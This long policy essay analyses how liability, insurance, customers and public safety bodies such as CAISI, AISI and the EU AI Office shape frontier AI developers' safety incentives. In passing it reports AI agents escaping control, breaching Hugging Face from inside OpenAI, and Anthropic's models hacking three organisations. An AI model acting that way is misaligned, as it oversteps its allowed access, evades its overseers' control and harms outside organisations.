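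A negligence rule can get companies to spend more on safety than strict liability does. Under negligence, a company pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires, so spending the full $3.2 billion would free it from liability. The $100 billion developer would still break the rule, because $1 billion of safety spending plus $1 billion of expected damages is cheaper than complying. But a developer worth more than $250 billion would obey it, whereas under strict liability a developer of that size would spend only about $1.6 billion. To apply the rule, a court has to know how much care was enough, which is hard to judge for a technology that its own makers don't fully understand.

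Anthropic's shares would probably collapse after a disaster of that size. The $131.8 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September is therefore a better guide to what victims could recover than its market value, which was about $1.1 trillion at its offer price.

Liability also does little about distance, since companies discount future damages too and the managers responsible may have left before the trial.

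### Where lawsuits stop

A victim has to show who caused the harm and, in many cases, that the person or company responsible was at fault. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, uses the breach of Hugging Face as its example. Showing that an agent had gone rogue would probably not be enough for a claim against its operator. The claimant would also have to show that the operator had been careless in guarding against the breach or in responding to it.

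OpenAI's published account might help with that, since the company admits its staff noticed the agents' internet access in May. But a company that expects to be sued has a reason to be less candid next time. Blame is also harder to assign when several companies are involved. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* points out that a developer, an evaluation vendor and a customer may each control part of the same system.

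Some harm is too indirect for a lawsuit to address. In a post for LawAI, a legal think tank, the law professor Gabriel Weil writes that it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold a lab liable for what its rivals do when its advances push them to move faster and take less care. Even if courts could make labs pay for that harm, the labs in Gan's model would still have a commercial prize to race for. A large enough catastrophe could also leave nobody to sue, or no court able to collect damages.

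The lawsuits that companies do face mostly concern other things. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9 percent of the cases and copyright claims 11.2 percent. These cases encourage developers to be careful with other people's data and inventions, but give them very little reason to study how a future model might escape.

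### Insurance as a yearly bill

Insurance can bring a distant loss into this year's budget. If an insurer covered the developer's full potential loss of $1 trillion and charged only the expected loss, the premium would be $10 billion a year at a 1 percent annual risk and $3.2 billion at 0.32 percent. If the developer lowered its risk to 0.32 percent by spending another $2.2 billion on safety, it would save $6.8 billion a year in premiums, and even a manager who planned to leave in two years would see the saving.

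The developer wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because nine tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. A law could require it to, but Shavell found that this works only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If it can't, the premium stays the same however the company behaves, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to take any care. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches a similar conclusion.

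An insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but not how well the plant trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer could test an AI model's filters itself, but it would struggle to find out whether the developer's managers listen to the safety team.

Insurers have a mixed record at improving safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists cases in which they enforced safety codes, audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. In other cases they charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. The US nuclear industry's mutual insurer could use detailed inspection grades, which no AI insurer has yet.

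### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers have begun to resolve this ambiguity by excluding AI.

In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. The wording, quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for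 general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

That number overstates the retreat, since a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had requested. Insurers that exclude AI may also lose customers. In October the largest broker, Marsh, told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise its clients to look for other insurers.

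Insurers worry most about many claims at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. But thousands of businesses rely on the same few models, so a single fault could lead to claims from all of them.

New policies designed for AI do involve some inspection. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a model for weaknesses and checks the client's risk management before offering cover, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). It refuses to cover some uses, such as medical diagnosis. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) reports that underwriters now also ask for test records and evaluation results, and an insurer may later refuse a claim if a company's answers turn out to be wrong.

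This makes it costlier to exaggerate precautions, but it can also discourage companies from recording problems. David Sacks has suggested that under the White House Accord, an insurer could use an internally reported safety issue to deny executives personal liability cover. Executives might respond by fixing such issues or by stopping staff from recording them.

AI insurance policies cover only a small fraction of the potential losses. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is 0.005 percent of a $1 trillion loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. Self-insurance makes a company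 keep reserves, but it doesn't bring in an outside inspector.

Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* notes that insurance for cyberattacks went through a similar stage, when policies either didn't mention the risk or excluded it, before a dedicated market developed. But cyberattacks are frequent, so insurers had claims to learn from.

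### Compulsory cover and damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes ways to extend liability, including requiring developers to carry insurance to train or deploy advanced systems. In a later talk at the Berkman Klein Center, he described insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. He also wants courts to respond to near misses by awarding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss.

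Suppose a careless practice creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the company could pay only $100 billion. That leaves $900 million a year in expected harm that no court could recover after the catastrophe. If the same practice also causes a minor breach about once every ten years, a court could cover this gap by adding $9 billion in near-miss damages for each breach. The company would then face the same expected cost as if it could pay for the catastrophe in full, and it would face that cost sooner, while it still had the money.

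Weil acknowledges that this approach fails for dangers that give no warning. A company might also concentrate on preventing or hiding minor breaches, which would save it money without making the catastrophe much less likely. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and a company would surely argue that such an award violated its constitutional right to due process.

The most serious objection to both proposals is that nobody has the loss data to calculate the figures. If an insurer put the risk in the earlier example at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, its premium would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. With no record of past catastrophes to check estimates against, the insurer with the most optimistic one would win the business until a disaster happened. Insurers do sell some cover for nuclear accidents and terrorism, so pricing is possible with scarce data, but a poor estimate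 could make insurance cheap for a dangerous developer.

A legal requirement for enormous cover would also amount to a ban if nobody sold it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests a narrower requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages a few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one that they own together. Joint owners would each have a financial reason to want the others inspected. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. The paper's author works for an AI insurance company, which would presumably welcome a mandate, although he says the company did not fund the research.

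Legal scholars also disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for people who have no say in their decisions. The disagreement matters less for ordinary harms, where courts can work alongside a regulator. For harms too large for any company to pay for, the case for rules made in advance seems stronger.

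### What customers pay for

Customers reward reliability, security and careful data handling because they benefit directly. But a customer who pays for protection against a catastrophe gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

Suppose a safeguard reduces the expected harm to the world by $1 billion a year. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, that is 12.5 cents each. Even if a developer had 100 million customers and charged each the full value of their own protection, it would raise only $12.5 million a year. Some customers would pay more out of concern for others, but a developer can't count on that when a rival sells a similar model for less.

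Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 fit this picture. Its revenue grew by 45 percent even though it disclosed that quarter that its models had hacked three organisations. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing and blames models that users disliked, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and problems with data retention for Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Buyers notice all of these in their own work. But this is one commentator's interpretation, and total revenue can't show whether particular businesses left because of the breaches or joined because they trusted Anthropic's response.

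Insurers' exclusions could make business customers more demanding. A company whose policy no longer covers AI errors has to bear those losses itself, so it has more reason to choose a reliable model or insist that the developer compensate it. That would pass some of the cost back to developers, but only for harm that customers or the people they serve can trace to the product.

### A customer that punished restraint

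A powerful customer can also press a lab to loosen its safety restrictions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but negotiations over how the military could use Claude later broke down, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

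In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it keep Anthropic's products out of contractors' government work as well. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
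|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it | The restrictions built into Claude could make it unreliable for military work, whatever Anthropic's motives |

The majority in Washington had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law depends on what the company does, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that openly enforcing restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. The majority's concern is partly reasonable, because an army needs to know that its software will work, but the department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. By blacklisting Anthropic,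 it also showed every other developer what could happen if they refused.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling affects work for the Defense Department, not the whole federal government. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated 13 November, warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins.

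The dispute could also hurt Anthropic's sales to customers with no military business. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts because of the dispute. The company also said that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company expects to continue its advocacy anyway. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, so the warnings don't show that Anthropic has lost commercial customers.

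Anthropic kept its restrictions after they became costly, and few of the industry's voluntary promises have been tested in this way. But the contract itself was worth little more than a day of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It would be much harder to refuse a customer, or a group of customers, that brought in a fifth of its sales.

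## How public safety bodies keep their money and people

The US government runs a small office that tests Anthropic's models for dangers, even though it blacklisted the company over its limits on military use. Britain and the European Union have similar bodies. A public safety body doesn't lose customers by taking its time, but it relies on politicians for money and competes with AI companies for staff.

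Whether a public AI safety body can keep working depends largely on five things. Its legal basis determines who can abolish it or change its task, and the source and length of its funding determine how far ahead it can hire. It has to pay enough to attract people who could work for a developer, and it needs access to models before their release. It also needs a political patron powerful enough to defend its budget and make other officials listen to its findings.

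### Three bodies compared

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as a taskforce and is now part of the government's science department. It has no basis in statute and can't order developers to do anything. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. That year's spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29, so the institute can plan several years ahead. It reports more than 100 technical staff and access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources.

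The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress funds it one year at a time. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is split over two years.

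The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the office has about 145 employees. In July, Stan (2026) counted 36 who supervise the most powerful models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and in October, Uuk (2026) put the number at about 40 (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

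| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute | No statute | AI Act |
| Funding | Multi-year settlement | Yearly appropriation, plus a loan | Commission budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | About 145, with 36 to 40 on the most powerful models |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand it |
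| Power to fine developers | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |

The AI Office's unit for advanced models has no separate public budget comparable to those of the other two. If each of 40 employees cost the Commission €150,000 a year, the unit's staff would cost €6 million a year, or about $7 million.

All these sums are tiny compared with a developer's spending. Anthropic spent about $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $190 million a day, judging by its revenue and operating loss. The table converts pounds at about $1.34, the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

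| | Yearly money, in US dollars | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | $89 million | 11 hours |
| US CAISI, including half the loan | $15 million | Just under 2 hours |
| EU unit for advanced models, assumed staff cost | $7 million | 53 minutes |

A tester doesn't need to spend as much as the company it tests, and most of Anthropic's costs have nothing to do with safety. The difference in spending matters more when a public body competes with developers for the same researchers and chips.

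### What a legal basis protects

CAISI shows how much a government can change a safety body without asking Congress. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, "pivoting away from 'safety'", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In September 2026 the president told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

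CAISI's leadership has been just as unsettled. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Commerce Department gave no reason (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the center still had no permanent head in November.

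In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, though two sources told Transformer that the testing continued. CAISI therefore kept its budget and its work, but outsiders no longer benefited from its findings, so a stable budget is a poor guide to whether such a body still does its job. Secrecy can be justified, since a report on a model's weaknesses may help attackers. But no law required the administration to publish at any particular time, so it didn't have to give a reason for stopping.

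Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory basis either, yet it survived the change from Conservative to Labour government in July 2024. Labour renamed it from the AI Safety Institute but kept funding it. A statute matters less when both main parties want a body to exist, but without a statute the institute would have little protection if either party changed its mind.

The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis, and it used its new powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. In the first, the Office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI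 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

The law secures the office's task, but the office may not have enough staff to read the answers and test the models. Dagens PS cites a researcher's estimate that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people, about four times as many as the office has. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office. These part-time advisers can't replace permanent staff.

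### Staff and models from the companies being tested

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to serve temporary "tours of duty". CAISI's ordinary budget of $10 million would pay for only 33 experts if each cost $300,000 a year, with nothing left for computing power. In Brussels, rigid salary scales slow hiring. Britain's institute pays technical staff an allowance on top of civil service salaries, and has advertised jobs at up to about £145,000.

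Hiring from developers also carries political risks. Former employees know how the models work; Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, for example, once led alignment research on OpenAI's language models. But Transformer reports that people attributed Burns' removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, his former employer. A less visible risk is that officials who expect to return to a developer will avoid offending one.

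Public safety bodies also depend on developers for access to unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with other companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none, which is more access than most outsiders get. But the agreements are voluntary, and developers have no legal duty to act on what CAISI finds.

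The same is true in Britain. Politico reported in April 2024 that several developers hadn't let Britain's institute test models before release, months after agreeing to at the Bletchley Park summit. Access seems to have improved since. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI does worse work, because CAISI also tests models in classified settings and can't publish what it learns there.

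The British government's new biosecurity program will rely even more on developers. It has £165 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, but officials who had planned their research around free access would find it awkward to criticise the companies that supplied it.

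### Why the budgets swing

A new government can change a safety body's purpose, particularly if the previous government made the body a symbol. On his first day back in office, President Trump repealed Biden's order on AI risks. His administration then dropped the requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, AP reports.

Rivalry with China can also bring in money. In budget slides from June, NIST (2026) proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, while cutting funding for NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The stated aims are to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure America's "marketplace dominance". Some of the increase might pay for safety tests, but nothing in the slides guarantees this. Congress had already told NIST to evaluate Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's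 *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. A testing office can benefit from this rivalry as long as its findings help its own country, but it would be less welcome if it recommended delaying an American model.

In Europe, the pressure comes partly from Washington. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" when the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a law other than the AI Act. The Commission can resist such threats, but they give it a reason to choose its first AI cases cautiously.

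These bodies also suffer because voters neglect preparedness. Publishing findings is one of the few ways a testing office can show taxpayers what they paid for, and CAISI can no longer do it.

Accidents help public safety bodies get funding, although unevenly. On 24 October, after a summer in which AI agents escaped, the British government promised AISI an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over three years, that would raise AISI's yearly budget from £66 million to £106 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* adds that a new National Agentic Security Unit will get £40 million to investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

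The day after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, Kratsios agreed in Washington that CAISI could use more resources. But on 12 November, the spending bill for the fiscal year that began in October was still a committee draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). CAISI's money needs approval from both chambers of Congress and the president, whereas a British government with a majority can decide on extra money and announce it within days.

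### The use of a patron

Britain's institute has had leaders with connections in senior government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be the top AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ. CAISI, by contrast, had a marginal role when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model in question, but that its findings had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over.

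The White House may now be giving CAISI political backing. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) found in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Critics fear political staff will soften its findings to please the industry.

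A patron can get an inconvenient result to the president quickly, but can also keep it from everyone else. An office that has a patron but no statutory duty to publish is therefore hard to trust, even if its tests are excellent.

### Drug companies that pay for their own reviews

Safety agencies can charge industry fees instead of relying on yearly appropriations. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began doing so after Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Drug companies had complained for years about slow reviews, and the agency was short of reviewers. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in 1993 and about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026.

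In return for industry fees, the FDA accepted deadlines, such as deciding on 90 percent of standard applications within a year. It renegotiates these targets with the industry every five years, when Congress has to renew the fees. Congress also required the agency to keep spending a minimum amount of tax money on reviews, so that the fees would add to its budget rather than replace tax money.

The fees sped up drug reviews, as the companies wanted. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drug applications had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The drug review staff grew from about 1,300 in 1992 to about 2,300 in 2000. But staffing for the FDA's other work shrank, partly because the agency had to protect its spending on drug reviews when money was tight.

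Fees also seem to give reviewers some protection from politics. When the health department announced about 3,500 job cuts at the FDA in March 2025, it said the cuts wouldn't affect drug reviewers. But the agency lost support staff, and reviewers depend on them.

Studies disagree about whether review deadlines made approved drugs less safe. The audit agency found that 3.10 percent of new drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47 percent of those approved between 1993 and 2000, a difference too small to mean much. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later or to need severe warnings than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a later study by Carpenter and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern.

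Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster drug approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn. So the program may well have been good for patients overall, even if rushed decisions were worse. The argument for speed applies poorly to AI, and less well than the evidence against deadlines, because a patient can die waiting for a drug, while few people would die waiting another month for a better chatbot.

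Another lesson is that limits on what the fees may pay for can leave gaps in oversight. At first the FDA couldn't use them to monitor drugs after approval, and Congress lifted that restriction only in stages, in 2002 and 2007. An AI body that charged only for tests before release would have the same gap. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, in tests that no launch fee would have covered.

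### Reactor owners and the charge of dependence

Since 1990, the law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover most or nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses. Owners pay more than $5 million a year for each power reactor, plus an hourly rate for reviews and inspections of their own plants. They can't refuse to pay or choose another regulator.

Regulators funded by the industry they oversee may go easy on it. In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had let the owner postpone an inspection that might have found the damage earlier. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that they did so in large part to spare the company the cost of shutting down early.

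That was a serious failure, but fees don't explain it well. The owner would have owed its annual fee whether or not the plant shut down for an inspection. Officials funded by taxes can also worry too much about a company's costs, especially if members of Congress complain on its behalf. Compulsory fees set by a formula give a company little to bargain with. A developer that can choose its evaluator, or end a voluntary testing agreement, has far more influence than a reactor owner that must pay the NRC.

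The FDA's fees are more open to the charge of making a regulator dependent on industry, because every five years the agency has to negotiate its targets with the companies that pay the fees. These negotiations create more of the dependence than the money does, even though fees now fund about two thirds of the agency's human drugs program, which could hardly function if Congress let them lapse.

Fees haven't protected the NRC from politicians either. Congress still sets its budget, and a 2019 law capped the annual charge for operating reactors after owners objected to rising costs. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reorganise its staff. He dismissed one of its commissioners the following month.

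An AI regulator would have very few companies to charge. If five developers shared the cost equally and one dropped out, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income, whereas closing one of the roughly 94 US power reactors removes about 1 percent of the annual reactor charges. The NRC makes up for lost fees by recalculating its charges each year to bring in the required total. The cost needn't be a problem, since Anthropic could pay an entire $100 million budget with 0.15 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

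Under its Digital Services Act, the EU already charges large online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income for their supervision. The AI Act has no such fee. Uuk notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI could be charged. But a company with no profit owes nothing, and some of the largest spenders among AI developers make losses. A levy on them would have to be based on something like revenue or computing power.

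### Putting CAISI into law

The main remedy before the US Congress is the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, which would establish CAISI in law. The House science committee advanced it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year and order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST.

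Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact figure. Transformer reports that a House rule stopped lawmakers from authorising more than $20 million. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money each year in a separate bill.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to give its members technical advice. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office and it closed, although Congress never repealed the law. A statute would protect CAISI from a president who wanted to abolish it, but not from a Congress that stopped funding it.

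A law requiring CAISI to release its assessments, with exceptions for dangerous details, could have prevented some of the damage of 2026, because the administration could not have stopped publication so easily. Obernolte's bill is more modest. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, a little better.

A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million, moved CAISI out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private auditors of AI models. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately, and the Frontier Act includes a version of the licensing system. CAISI's legal status has also become a bargaining chip. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* proposed that safety advocates accept narrow limits on state AI laws in exchange for formal authorisation of CAISI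 and other federal rules.

Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says that the bill, like the Frontier Act, will lapse unless Congress passes it before January, when Democrats take over the committees. Obernolte will then be in the minority, which may hurt CAISI less than it would an office with supporters in only one party. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said in June that she would have voted for the $100 million.
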